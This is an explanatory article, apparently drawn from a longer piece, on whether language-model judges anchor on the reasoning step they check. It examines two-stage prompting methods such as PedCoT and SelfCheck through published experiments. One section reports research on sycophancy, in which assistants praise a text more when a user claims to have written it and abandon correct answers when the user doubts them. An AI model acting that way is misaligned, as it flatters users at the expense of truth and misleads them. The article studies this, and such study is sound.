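# Why language models anchor on a step they are asked to check, and how two-stage prompting tries to prevent it

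## What does it mean for a model to anchor on the step it is checking?

A language model such as GPT-4 can solve a problem in numbered written steps. It can also act as a judge, reading a finished solution and reporting whether a given step is right. Automatic marking of mathematics and systems that try to correct their own work both depend on this kind of judging. Early models were bad at it, and one suspected reason is that the judge relies on the step it is shown instead of working out what the step should contain. Two-stage prompting is meant to correct this. In the first prompt, the model analyses the problem without seeing the step, and in the second it sees the step and compares it with its analysis.

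Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, print a short example of the kind of thing a judge has to catch. The problem is to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. In outline, the model's solution runs:

1. The first letters are h, p, p and c.
2. So credulity comes first, then hypochlorite, then ponderosa and phone in some order.
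3. The second letters of ponderosa and phone are o and h.
4. So phone comes before ponderosa, and the order is credulity, phone, ponderosa.
5. The answer is credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

Step 4 is wrong, because it has lost hypochlorite. (The final answer is right all the same, which happens more often than one might think.)

Someone checking step 4 could cover it up, write out the order from steps 1 to 3, and compare the result with the real step 4. Their version would have four words, so they would see that step 4 is missing one. They could instead read step 4 first and look for a fault in it. Credulity does come before phone, and phone does come before ponderosa. Nothing in the line is false, so a checker who only goes over what is there may well accept it.

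Step 4 is the target step here, meaning the step being checked. A judge can take its answer from the target step's wording if it reads the step before working it out, but not if it works it out first. Psychologists have several names for the errors that reading first might cause.

### Anchoring, sycophancy and confirmation bias

Anchoring began as an idea in psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical stimuli. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman later used it to explain errors in everyday estimates, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They observed that people often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, but adjust too little, so different starting points produce different estimates. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or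 below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Another of their experiments is closer to checking a solution, because the anchor was the subject's own unfinished work. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, and those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time, and stayed too close to the result they had reached.

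In error-finding, anchoring is a shift in a model's judgement toward a value or idea it was shown beforehand, compared with the judgement it would make without seeing it. For example, a model would be anchoring if it wrote all four words when producing step 4 unaided, but only three after seeing the three-word version. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2024) call the suspected effect "lazy LLMs" (large language models) in *LLMs can Find Mathematical Reasoning Mistakes by Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought*.

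The analogy with the wheel is imperfect because a wheel of fortune carries no information about Africa, while a step written by a competent solver is usually right. So it is sensible for the model to shift its answer somewhat toward the step. The shift becomes a fault when the step is wrong and the model would have been right without seeing it.

Sycophancy is a response to a person's opinion, which need not appear in the step being checked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, in particular by giving answers that match a user's beliefs rather than the truth. They asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematics solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with an added remark such as "I wrote the solution" or "I really dislike the solution". The assistants commented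 more positively on the same text when the user said they liked it or had written it, and more negatively when the user said they disliked it.

In another of their tests, the user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. Anchoring on a step can only pull a verdict toward what the step contains, whereas sycophancy pulls it toward whatever the user seems to think, so a doubtful user can make a model find errors that do not exist. To tell the two apart, one would keep the step fixed and change only the user's remark. When a prompt gives no hint of the user's opinion, sycophancy in this sense is much less likely to affect the verdict.

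The boundary is less clear in practice. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five core ways of measuring sycophancy and find it hard to separate from neighbouring concepts. They also point out that the word traditionally implies insincerity for personal gain, which is an awkward motive to attribute to a model. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, avoid the question of motive by measuring how far a user's claim moves an answer separately from how firmly the model first held that answer. Measurements of checkers need the same separation, because a model that was only guessing at step 4 is easily swayed by a different suggestion.

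The standard definition of confirmation bias, from Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), is seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor existing beliefs, expectations or a current hypothesis. Nickerson stresses that it can occur without a personal stake. His stock example is a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the triplet 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind it by proposing other triplets. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then propose only triplets that fit their guess. If the real rule is "any increasing numbers", all of those triplets fit it too, so the tests don't reveal that the guess is wrong.

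A judge with confirmation bias would start from the hypothesis that the step is right and run only checks that the step can pass. One such check is to go through step 4 and confirm each pair of neighbours. The judge's written reasoning would then contain a series of true confirmations and no test that the step could fail. Anchoring and confirmation bias can easily occur together, and a bare verdict of "correct" is not enough to tell them apart.

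### Why a wrong verdict proves little

The judge might pass step 4 because it anchored on the step, deferred to a user, looked only for evidence that the step was correct, or is bad at alphabetical order.

*SelfCheck* (Miao, Teh and Rainforth, 2023) gives several reasons to think that a model may miss errors because it lacks skill at checking. A judge has to understand what the step is trying to do, collect the relevant facts from earlier steps, and then check it, and a direct request asks for all of this at once. Checking is also rarer than solving in the text that models learn from. And the judge's errors probably resemble those of the model that wrote the step, most obviously when the same model does both. A model that believes 7 × 8 is 54 will write 54 and then approve it, even if seeing the written answer has no influence on its judgment.

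Another, simpler possibility is that the model outputs "correct" by default, whatever the input. It would then miss many errors without its answers shifting toward the content of any step.

Counting wrong verdicts therefore can't show whether a model is anchoring. A useful test compares the same model's verdicts on the same steps when it sees them early and when it doesn't, with the rest of the request unchanged.

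### The solutions and the scores

The main experiments on hiding the step use two sets of 300 solutions, and people had already marked the steps in both.

One set is the arithmetic part of BIG-Bench Mistake, which Tyen and colleagues built from solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model. The problems are sums that take about five steps to solve. At least three people marked each solution, stopping at the first wrong step, since later errors may just be consequences of it. They agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.984 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement. They found a mistake in 238 solutions and none in the other 62.

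Tyen and colleagues picked 45 solutions with a right final answer and 255 with a wrong one, yet 62 solutions are labeled free of mistakes. So at least 17 of those 62 had their final answer marked wrong even though the annotators found no mistake in the steps. The annotators may have missed a mistake, or the automatic comparison of answers, which required an exact match, may have rejected right answers written in an unexpected form. In either case, scores on the 62 "correct" solutions are somewhat noisy.

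The other, harder set comes from PRM800K, a public collection of about 800,000 labels on individual steps in solutions to high-school competition mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues drew 300 solutions from it at random, 85 of them correct. The sample has 3,736 steps, or about twelve per solution. Each step is labelled positive, negative or neutral in PRM800K, and Jiang and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct.

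Three counts matter for what follows:

- **Wrong solutions caught:** how many of the 238 (or 215) flawed solutions the judge calls flawed, wherever it puts the blame.
- **Correct solutions accepted:** how many of the 62 (or 85) sound solutions the judge passes.
- **First mistake located:** how many of the 300 the judge gets exactly right, by naming the step with the first mistake or, for a sound solution, by finding none.

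None of these is reliable on its own, because both sets contain mostly flawed solutions. A judge that condemned every solution would catch all 238 arithmetic failures and judge about 79% of that set correctly. A judge that approved every solution would score about 21% on location, because it would be right about the 62 sound ones. A judge that anchors on wrong steps should catch few flawed solutions and accept most sound ones, but so should a judge that says "correct" by default.

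### What the early tests found

In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, solutions it had written and asked whether the reasoning was correct. They used 50 sound solutions and 50 flawed ones from each of six sets of problems. In each set, the model accepted 48 to 50 of the sound solutions but caught only 1 to 3 of the flawed ones. Miao and colleagues later wrote that models judge such answers correct more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are. That figure is still cited, although it comes from a single model checking whole solutions at once.

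It is tempting to see anchoring here, but Ling and colleagues proposed something else. They suspected that the model lost its way among irrelevant premises, meaning all the facts and earlier steps that have no bearing on the step at fault. So they had solutions written in a format that lists the premises of each step, and asked about one step at a time. Averaged over the six sets of problems, the results were:

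| What GPT-3.5 had in front of it | Sound reasoning accepted | Flawed reasoning caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, no worked example | 98% | 4% |
| Whole solution, two worked examples | 97% | 7% |
| One step, all premises, one worked example | 66% | 48% |
| One step, needed premises only, no worked example | 75% | 31% |
| One step, needed premises only, one worked example | 85% | 54% |

The irrelevant premises do seem to matter, but mostly for false alarms. Removing them raised the acceptance of sound steps from 66% to 85%, but the catch rate for flawed steps only from 48% to 54%. The catch rate had risen much more, from 7% to 48%, with the move from whole solutions to single steps, even with every premise still included. The format of the solutions changed at the same point, so that move may not explain the whole increase. The target step was visible in every row, yet the same model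 that approved nearly everything caught about half of the flawed steps once the question was narrower. For anchoring, this means that a visible step cannot be the whole reason the model approves bad work.

Tyen and colleagues asked models to name the step with the first mistake, not just to judge whether a solution was sound. They tried five models on five kinds of problem, and GPT-4, judging step by step, got the best overall result, 52.87%. On the arithmetic set, GPT-3.5 behaved much as Ling and colleagues had found. When asked about whole solutions, it accepted 60 of the 62 sound ones and located none of the 238 mistakes. GPT-4 located 99 of the 238 mistakes but accepted only 33 of the 62 sound solutions. Anchoring on a sound solution would hardly lead a model to find faults in it, so these false alarms look much more like a lack of skill.

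Tyen and colleagues also found that a model could repair an error once the error had been located. They cut off each of PaLM 2's solutions just before the first mistake, had the same model write that step again, and let it continue to an answer. On arithmetic, 46 of the 255 wrong answers became right and none of the 45 right answers became wrong. When they cut at a random step instead, 27 became right and 4 became wrong. On a task about keeping track of shuffled objects, 112 of 255 wrong answers became right, compared with 52 for a random cut.

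Correcting 46 out of 255 is a low success rate to describe as "can correct". But PaLM 2 wrote each replacement without seeing the faulty step, so these repairs are consistent with the idea that a model can sometimes do better without the step than its judging suggests. However, Tyen and colleagues found that the model often wrote exactly the same step again, even though it could not see the step to copy it, and they had to allow it up to eight attempts to produce a different one.

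## How does two-stage prompting hide the step?

A language model can only use what it learned in training and the text in front of it, so hiding a step only requires leaving it out of the prompt. Telling the model what to write in its place is harder. Someone who covers up step 4 of the alphabetical-order solution can guess what belongs there because there is little left to do, but halfway through a competition problem there may be several sensible next moves. If the model picks a different move from the solver, its version will be hard to compare with the target step.

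Pedagogical Chain-of-Thought (PedCoT), by Jiang and colleagues, asks the model to predict what the next step should contain, given only the question and the steps so far. SelfCheck, an earlier method by Miao and colleagues, first shows the model the step and asks for a one-sentence description of its aim. A separate request, which leaves out the step, then asks the model to achieve that aim.

Many checking prompts hide other parts of the solution but still show the step being checked. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) includes a prompt for reviewing physics solutions one step at a time, with all later steps hidden. The judge decides whether the current step introduces the first genuine error, and gives a probability from 0 to 100. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a model pick out the earlier steps that the target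 step depends on, then asks whether the target step follows from them. With both prompts, the judge reads the target step before working out what that step should be, so it could still anchor on what it read.

### PedCoT's two requests

PedCoT goes through a solution one step at a time and makes two requests for each step. The first contains the question and the steps before the target step. The model has to list three things that the next step should contain:

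- the mathematical concepts it should use,
- the analysis it should make,
- the calculations it should carry out.

Jiang and colleagues based this division on Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education that sorts thinking into levels, from remembering facts, through understanding and applying them, up to evaluating and creating. The three lists roughly match the bottom three levels. A teacher might use the same division to work out whether a pupil didn't know the rule, misread the problem, or made an arithmetic mistake.

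The second request reveals the target step. The model extracts the same three things from it, compares each with its own prediction, and gives each comparison one of four labels. A step fails only if the model labels any of the three comparisons a contradiction. The solution fails at its first failed step, which the method reports as the first mistake. If no step fails, the solution passes.

Suppose PedCoT were checking step 4 of the alphabetical-order solution. The first request would contain the four words and steps 1 to 3. A good reply would say that the next step should use alphabetical order, order phone and ponderosa by their second letters, and arrive at credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa. This list isn't really a calculation, but it plays the same part here. The model would then see the real step 4. Its concept and analysis match the reply, but its result has three words instead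 of four, and one contradiction is enough to fail the step.

### A wrong step rejected for a poor reason

Jiang and colleagues give one complete example in an appendix, with both prompts and both replies. The target step is arccos(arcsin x) = x, where arcsin x is the angle whose sine is x and arccos x is the angle whose cosine is x. It looks a little like the identity arccos(cos x) = x, which is true for x between 0 and π, but it is wrong because arccos undoes the cosine, not the arcsine.

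Trying x = 0 shows that the step is wrong. The arcsine of 0 is 0, and the arccosine of 0 is π/2, or about 1.57, so the left side is 1.57 and the right side is 0. The two sides agree at only one value of x, close to 0.695.

PedCoT correctly rejects the step, but for a flawed reason. The model gave its first "contradiction" label because the step did not mention an identity the model had predicted. Leaving out an identity doesn't contradict it, and a correct step could easily leave out the same one because the solver took another route or thought it too obvious to write down.

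That one label is enough to fail the step under PedCoT's rule, so the method could have reached the right verdict here without noticing that the equation is false. Anyone scoring only the verdicts would count this as a full success and could not tell it from a case where the model found the real error.

The wording of the second prompt may be partly to blame. It describes the model's own first-stage output as "correct", although nobody has checked it. If the model assumes the prediction is correct, anything the step lacks can look like a fault in the step. The word "correct" is also a cue, meaning a statement in the prompt that suggests a verdict. Hiding the step is supposed to stop the model from anchoring on the solver's work, but this wording gives it a reason to anchor on its own work instead. One example can't show that the word caused the bad label. Running the same two requests with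 a neutral description, such as "another attempt", would be an easy way to test this.

### SelfCheck's four requests

SelfCheck first identifies what the step is trying to do, rather than predicting the step without a target. Miao and colleagues thought that a model with no specific target would produce an arbitrary step that was useless for comparison.

Their worked example asks for the area inside a curve. The curve consists of the complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z equals 1/6. The solver, itself a language model, writes z as x + yi and finds that the real part of 1/z is x/(x² + y²). Setting this equal to 1/6 and rearranging gives 6x = x² + y², which is step 4, since the numbering starts at 0. The solution then continues:

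- **Step 5:** completing the square gives (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4.
- **Step 6:** this is a circle with centre (3/2, 0) and radius 3/2.
- **Step 7:** the area is 9π/4.

Step 5 is wrong. Multiplying it out gives x² + y² = 3x, when step 4 had 6x. To check it, SelfCheck makes four requests:

1. **Find the aim.** The model sees the question and steps 0 to 5, and has to say in a single sentence what step 5 does, without copying it. It replies that the step completes the square to put the equation in the standard form of a circle.
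2. **Collect the facts.** The model sees the question, split into numbered sentences, along with steps 0 to 4 and step 5 itself. It has to say which of them step 5 directly follows from. It answers that step 5 follows from step 4, and a simple text search pulls the number out of the reply.
3. **Regenerate the step.** The model sees only step 4, the sentence describing the aim, and a definition of z. It completes the square for itself and gets (x − 3)² + y² = 9, a circle of radius 3.
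4. **Compare.** The model sees its new version and the original step 5. It has to say whether the new version supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it, paying special attention to numbers. It notices that the radius is 3 in one and 3/2 in the other, and answers that they contradict each other.

The regenerated version is right, and the true area is 9π, four times the solver's answer. The regenerated working adds 9 and subtracts 9 on both sides, which achieves nothing, and then jumps to the correct equation. This does no harm because the comparison is mainly between conclusions.

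The "not directly related" label is for cases where agreement is hard to judge. If the aim is to simplify an equation, for instance, there may be several valid results that look different, so the model might produce a good answer that neither supports nor contradicts the original step.

Each request starts a new conversation. This matters more for SelfCheck than for PedCoT because SelfCheck's first two requests both contain the target step. If those messages stayed in the context during the third request, the model could still read the step it was regenerating. PedCoT doesn't have this problem within a step, because its first request comes before the model has seen the target step.

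The comparison request leaves out the question and all the earlier steps, so the model can detect that 3 and 3/2 differ but has very little basis for judging which is right. SelfCheck counts the disagreement against the original. Miao and colleagues defend this by arguing that a step is usually a small move from what came before, so a model given a clear aim and the right facts will usually get it right. In effect, SelfCheck favors the regenerated step about as much as PedCoT does, but its comparison prompt calls the two versions "Solution 1" and "Solution 2" and doesn't indicate which one is more reliable.

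The program also has a small weakness in how it reads the reply. It looks for the word "support" or "contradict" in the last line. Applied literally, that rule would count "does not support" as support.

### From labels to a verdict

SelfCheck doesn't fail a solution at the first contradiction. It combines the labels into a confidence score, w, between 0 and 1. If c is the number of steps labelled as contradicted and u is the number labelled as not directly related, the formula is

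w = 2 / (1 + e^(c + 0.3u)).

With no contradictions and no unrelated steps, w is 1. One unrelated step lowers it to about 0.85. If the circle solution has one contradiction, at step 5, and no unrelated steps, then c = 1, u = 0, and w = 2 / (1 + e), or about 0.54. A second contradiction would lower it to about 0.24.

Counting just one contradiction there is reasonable, although the final answer is also wrong, because SelfCheck checks only whether a step is right given the steps before it. If the circle had radius 3/2, its area would be 9π/4, so steps 6 and 7 are correct given the earlier steps.

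Miao and colleagues deliberately left the number of supported steps out of the formula, because including it would reward a solution for being long, and they think shorter solutions to the same question are generally better.

The score is mainly used in voting. A model solves the same problem several times, and each solution votes for its answer with weight w. Suppose two solutions reach the wrong answer, 9π/4, with one contradiction each, and one solution reaches the right answer, 9π, with none. The wrong answer wins with a total of 1.08 to 1. If each wrong solution had two contradictions, their total would fall to 0.48 and the right answer would win. Checking therefore changes the outcome only when it lowers the weights of the wrong solutions enough to offset their greater number.

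One can also use w to judge a single solution by accepting it if w is above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5 accepts solutions with one contradiction. This keeps sound solutions that have a single false contradiction, but it also accepts the circle solution, whose answer is wrong. A threshold of 0.6 would reject the circle solution, but also every sound solution with one false contradiction.

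PedCoT's stricter rule has the opposite weakness. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of good steps, independently of one another, would reject about 46% of sound solutions with twelve steps, which is about the average length in the PRM800K sample. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the actual figure could be quite different, but longer solutions give a strict judge more chances to go wrong. Each step also has three comparisons that could produce a false contradiction.

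These rules affect the results even if hiding the step has no effect. If the model reports more contradictions, whether because of the word "correct" in the prompt or for some other reason, PedCoT will catch more flawed solutions and accept fewer sound ones.

### What the model can see at each point

SelfCheck has an optional request that asks the model to define the variables in the solution. This request produced the definition of z in the circle example. It comes before the four main requests in the table below.

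| Request | Target step in view? | Other material the model works from | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PedCoT, stage 1 | No | Question and earlier steps | Expected concepts, analyses and calculations |
| PedCoT, stage 2 | Yes | Stage 1 output, presented as "correct" | The same three things from the step, with a label for each comparison |
| SelfCheck, define variables (optional) | Yes | Question and the entire solution, including later steps | A list of definitions |
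| SelfCheck, find the aim | Yes | Question and earlier steps | One sentence on what the step does |
| SelfCheck, collect the facts | Yes | Question and earlier steps | The facts and steps it follows from |
| SelfCheck, regenerate | No | The aim, the selected facts and any definitions | A new version of the step |
| SelfCheck, compare | Yes | The new version | Supports, contradicts or not directly related |

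SelfCheck's regeneration request never contains the target step, but everything in it has passed through an earlier request that did. The most obvious way for an error to get through is in the sentence describing the step's aim. In the circle example, that sentence was harmless because it named an operation and gave no numbers. If the model had written that the step "rewrites the equation as a circle of radius 3/2", the regeneration request would have contained the wrong radius. The model might well have adjusted its algebra to reach that radius, and the comparison would then have found that the two versions agreed. Jiang and colleagues make this criticism of SelfCheck, arguing that a wrong summary of the aim can lead to a new version that matches the wrong step.

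Miao and colleagues asked for a brief answer, with no copying, so that the original would influence the new version as little as possible. This should help when the error is in a number, but it can't help when the step has the wrong aim. Suppose step 7 found the circumference of the circle when the question asked for the area. A short, accurate summary would say that the step finds the circumference, so the model would find the circumference too, and the two would match. SelfCheck would miss the mistake because it only tests whether a step achieves its aim. PedCoT has a better chance of catching it, because its first stage would probably have predicted an area.

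The request for facts has a similar gap, because it asks what the step follows from, which may leave out something the step needed. In step 4 of the alphabetical-order solution, if the model lists only step 3, which concerns phone and ponderosa, the regeneration request will not mention hypochlorite, and the new version will probably omit it too. If the model also lists step 2, the request will include hypochlorite and the check can work. The optional definitions are a third route for errors, since the request that produces them includes the whole solution. If the solver wrote "let r = 3/2 be the radius" and the number is wrong, the definitions may repeat it.

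PedCoT's first stage closes all three routes. PedCoT also makes fewer requests than SelfCheck, with two per step instead of four, or five by Jiang and colleagues' count. Checking every step of the PRM800K sample would take PedCoT at most 7,472 requests, compared with 14,944 for SelfCheck's four main stages.

Because PedCoT hides the step, the model has to predict it without knowing which method the solver chose. After 6x = x² + y², completing the square is the usual next move, but a model could just as well switch to polar coordinates, where the curve is r = 6 cos θ, and still reach 9π. If the first stage predicted polar coordinates and the target step completed the square correctly, the concepts and calculations would look quite different, and the model would have to recognise that both were right. That is harder when the prompt has presented the model's own prediction as the correct one.

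## Does hiding the step explain the better results?

Jiang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 by merging PedCoT's two prompts into one. The model saw the target step from the start and wrote its analysis, comparison and labels in a single reply. They ran this one-stage version on the same 600 solutions as the normal two-stage version. The counts here are calculated from the percentages they report.

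| GPT-4 | Two-stage PedCoT | One-stage PedCoT |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake: flawed solutions accepted (of 238) | 9 | 35 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake: sound solutions accepted (of 62) | 39 | 40 |
| BIG-Bench Mistake: first mistake located (of 300) | 249 | 223 |
| PRM800K: flawed solutions accepted (of 215) | 39 | 85 |
| PRM800K: sound solutions accepted (of 85) | 62 | 53 |
| PRM800K: first mistake located (of 300) | 136 | 105 |

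When the prompt included the step, GPT-4 accepted almost four times as many flawed arithmetic solutions and more than twice as many flawed competition solutions. Those differences are too big to be chance, so something about the two-stage version helped.

The acceptance counts overstate how much the two-stage version helped on the competition problems. The "located" rows include sound solutions that the model accepted. Without those, two-stage PedCoT blamed the right step in 74 flawed solutions on PRM800K, compared with 52 for one-stage. The two-stage version caught 46 more flawed solutions but located only 22 more mistakes. It blamed the wrong step in 102 of the 176 flawed solutions it caught. On arithmetic the two gains were nearly equal, with 26 more flawed solutions caught and 27 more mistakes located.

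### The "lazy LLMs" explanation

Jiang and colleagues think that GPT-4 has trouble writing its own analysis when the prompt includes the step, and relies on the step instead. They use the name "lazy LLMs" because models "are inclined to cater to the ideas present in prompts". They conclude that two-stage prompting is necessary.

If copying is the full explanation, it should affect sound solutions too. A model that copies the step's content into its list of what the step should contain ends up comparing the step with itself, so it finds no contradiction whether the step is right or wrong. Two-stage PedCoT wrongly rejected 23 of the 85 sound competition solutions, so copying could have raised acceptance considerably.

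Acceptance of sound solutions instead fell from 62 to 53 with the step in view. That fall could be chance, since treating the two sets of verdicts as independent gives a rough 95% interval from a fall of 25 percentage points to a rise of 3. But acceptance of flawed solutions rose by 21 points on the same problems, and if copying alone had caused that, we would expect a clear rise for sound solutions too. With the step in view, GPT-4 seems to have become worse at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, not just more likely to accept solutions in general.

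The arithmetic set is a weaker test because its "sound" labels are noisy. Acceptance of solutions labeled sound rose only from 39 to 40, but some of the rejections may have been justified.

GPT-4 might both anchor on wrong steps and compare less carefully, with the new false alarms cancelling out the extra acceptances. One could test this by counting how often the model's one-stage predictions repeat the target step's error, and how often its two-stage predictions make the same error without having seen it. Jiang and colleagues don't report these counts.

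### Plainer prompts that also show the step

Jiang and colleagues also compared PedCoT with four simpler prompts, all of which show the target step:

- Direct-Step asks for a single word, yes or no, on each step.
- Vanilla asks the model to analyse whether the step is correct, then makes a second request for the label.
- Zero-shot CoT (chain of thought) adds an instruction to think step by step.
- Plan-and-Solve tells the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

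They ran these and SelfCheck on GPT-4 and on GPT-4 Turbo, its successor at the time. On the PRM800K problems, the counts were:

| Method | Is the step hidden? | GPT-4: flawed caught (of 215) | GPT-4: sound accepted (of 85) | GPT-4 Turbo: flawed caught | GPT-4 Turbo: sound accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Step | No | 152 | 46 | 173 | 45 |
| Vanilla | No | 172 | 47 | 207 | 28 |
| Zero-shot CoT | No | 163 | 59 | 203 | 39 |
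| Plan-and-Solve | No | 165 | 57 | 207 | 41 |
| One-stage PedCoT | No | 130 | 53 | not tested | not tested |
| SelfCheck | During regeneration | 142 | 69 | 138 | 68 |
| Two-stage PedCoT | During the first request | 176 | 62 | 188 | 62 |

One-stage PedCoT caught fewer flawed solutions than any other method. Even Direct-Step, which doesn't let GPT-4 reason in writing, caught 22 more. If seeing the step were enough to make GPT-4 approve bad work, the four simpler prompts should have done about as badly. So one-stage PedCoT probably has a problem that the simpler prompts don't.

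GPT-4 may have been "lazy" in the one-stage test only because of PedCoT's main instruction, which asks the model to list what the next step should contain. When the model can already see the step, the easiest way to comply is to copy it. The simpler prompts ask whether the step is correct, which the model can't answer by copying. If this explanation is right, hiding the step is necessary for PedCoT but not for checking in general.

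GPT-4 Turbo's results are even harder to reconcile with the simple explanation. With Vanilla, Zero-shot CoT and Plan-and-Solve, it caught 94% to 96% of the flawed solutions even though it could see the step, compared with 87% with PedCoT. Anchoring on the step would make the model accept too many solutions, but with those three prompts it accepted only 28 to 41 of the 85 sound ones.

PedCoT's advantage with GPT-4 Turbo therefore came mostly from fewer false alarms. Compared with Plan-and-Solve, it accepted 21 more sound solutions and missed 19 more flawed ones, for a total of 250 correct verdicts against 248. Because the sample has far fewer sound solutions than flawed ones, the gain was proportionally larger than the loss. PedCoT also located fewer mistakes on these problems, identifying the right step in 71 flawed solutions, compared with 74 for Vanilla, 77 for Zero-shot CoT and 74 for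 Plan-and-Solve. On arithmetic it located more, 218 against 200 for Plan-and-Solve, the best of the simpler prompts.

Such a trade-off may reflect greater strictness more than greater skill. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes how changing one internal state of a model, at the break before each paragraph of its check, makes it more or less likely to accept a step, even though the text it reads stays the same. A higher catch rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at checking. On PRM800K, however, two-stage PedCoT did better than the one-stage version on both flawed and sound solutions, which greater strictness alone would not explain.

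SelfCheck also hides the step, yet with GPT-4 Turbo it caught the fewest flawed solutions of any method in the table. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its summaries of each step's aim. On arithmetic, where the aims are simpler, SelfCheck came close to PedCoT: GPT-4 located 243 first mistakes with SelfCheck and 249 with PedCoT. A low threshold for its confidence score could also lead SelfCheck to accept flawed solutions. Under either explanation, leaving the step out of one request did not make the model a strict judge.

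### Two changes at once

The one-stage test can't isolate the effect of hiding the step, because merging the prompts both reveals the step and combines two requests into one. GPT-4 has to predict three things, extract three things from the step, compare them and choose three labels in one reply. A long list of instructions could cause more mistakes without any anchoring, as it does in people.

Merging the two stages also changes how the model's own analysis is presented to it. In two-stage PedCoT, a program cuts the first reply into three parts and pastes each part beside the instruction to compare it. With a single request, the program can't do this because the model hasn't written the analysis yet. Jiang and colleagues don't print their one-stage prompt, so it is unclear what they put there instead.

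The second prompt calls that analysis "correct", which could matter a good deal. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), recent models made much larger marking errors when given a false reference solution than when given none. If GPT-4 relies on its own pasted analysis in a similar way, two-stage PedCoT might reject more steps for that reason alone.

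The missing control would add the target step to PedCoT's first prompt and leave the second unchanged, so that the step is visible in both requests. If hiding the step explains the improvement, this version should accept about 85 flawed competition solutions, like one-stage PedCoT. If splitting the work into two requests explains it, the number should be near 39, like two-stage PedCoT. A number in between would mean that both contribute.

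The closest test to this control that Jiang and colleagues ran is "Vanilla Two-stage Prompting", which asks for an analysis and then separately for a label, but hides nothing. With GPT-4, it caught 172 of the flawed competition solutions, almost as many as PedCoT's 176. This could mean that splitting the task helps, but Vanilla also accepted 15 fewer sound solutions than PedCoT and lacks its instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of hiding the step.

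On 300 arithmetic solutions, GPT-4 located the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 140 with the Vanilla baseline, 223 with one-stage PedCoT and 249 with two-stage PedCoT. So 83 of the 109 extra successes came with one-stage PedCoT, which leaves the step visible. Hiding the step and splitting the prompt into two stages together added the other 26.

### SelfCheck with the step in view

A comparison by Miao and colleagues comes closer to separating the two changes. They replaced parts of SelfCheck with simpler checks, using GPT-3.5 on 100 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MathQA dataset. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of sound solutions accepted and the share of flawed solutions rejected, so a judge that approves everything scores 50%.

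| Check | Is the step visible during the check? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, one request | Yes | 55.0% |
| One step at a time, one request per step | Yes | 57.2% |
| One step, with only the facts it needs | Yes | 63.1% |
| The same, with a worked example | Yes | 64.2% |
| Full SelfCheck | Not during regeneration | 66.7% |

The biggest improvement, from 57.2% to 63.1%, came with the step fully visible, after two other changes. A separate request first picked out the facts that the step depended on, so the judge no longer had to search for them. The prompt also told the model to look for unsupported numbers, faulty reasoning and wrong calculations. Miao and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 5.9-point gain.

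Replacing the direct check with regeneration and comparison added another 3.6 points, or 2.5 over the version with a worked example. This gain can't be attributed to hiding the step alone, because here too several things changed together: the model solved the step instead of criticising it, used an extra request, and received a sentence describing the step's aim. Miao and colleagues take the improvement as support for their view that models are better at generating than at checking. That could be true even if hiding the step did nothing. Isolating the effect of hiding would require a comparison with a version in which the model regenerates the step while it can still see the original.

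The sample is also too small for a gap of 2.5 points to mean much. Miao and colleagues give no error bars for these scores and don't say how many solutions per question the scores are based on. With one solution per question, the standard error of each score would be nearly 5 points. With ten, if they were independent, it would be about 1.5 points, and the gap would still be compatible with no difference. All the checks ran on the same questions, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise than this. The jump to 63.1% is more likely to be real, though far from certain.

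SelfCheck improved results in larger tests, where a model produced two solutions to each problem and voted using SelfCheck's scores. On 500 MathQA questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59.2% with an ordinary majority vote to 64.6%, and GPT-4's rose from 78.3% to 80.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell slightly from 87.1% to 86.9% when it checked its own solutions, but rose to 88.1% when GPT-3.5 checked them.

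Oddly, the weaker model is the better checker. Miao and colleagues suggest this may be because two different models make less similar errors. That would also limit how much hiding the step can help when a model checks its own work. The GSM8K difference is only about one point, so it supports this explanation but doesn't establish it.

### What the model writes before it sees the step

Jiang and colleagues tested the three parts of PedCoT's analysis by removing one at a time, on a quarter of each data set, or 75 solutions. The step stayed hidden during the first request throughout. Removing the instruction about concepts, or the one about analyses, cost at most three correctly located solutions out of 75. Removing the instruction about calculations did far more damage:

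| Correctly located, out of 75 | Full PedCoT | Without the calculation instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, BIG-Bench Mistake | 68 | 21 |
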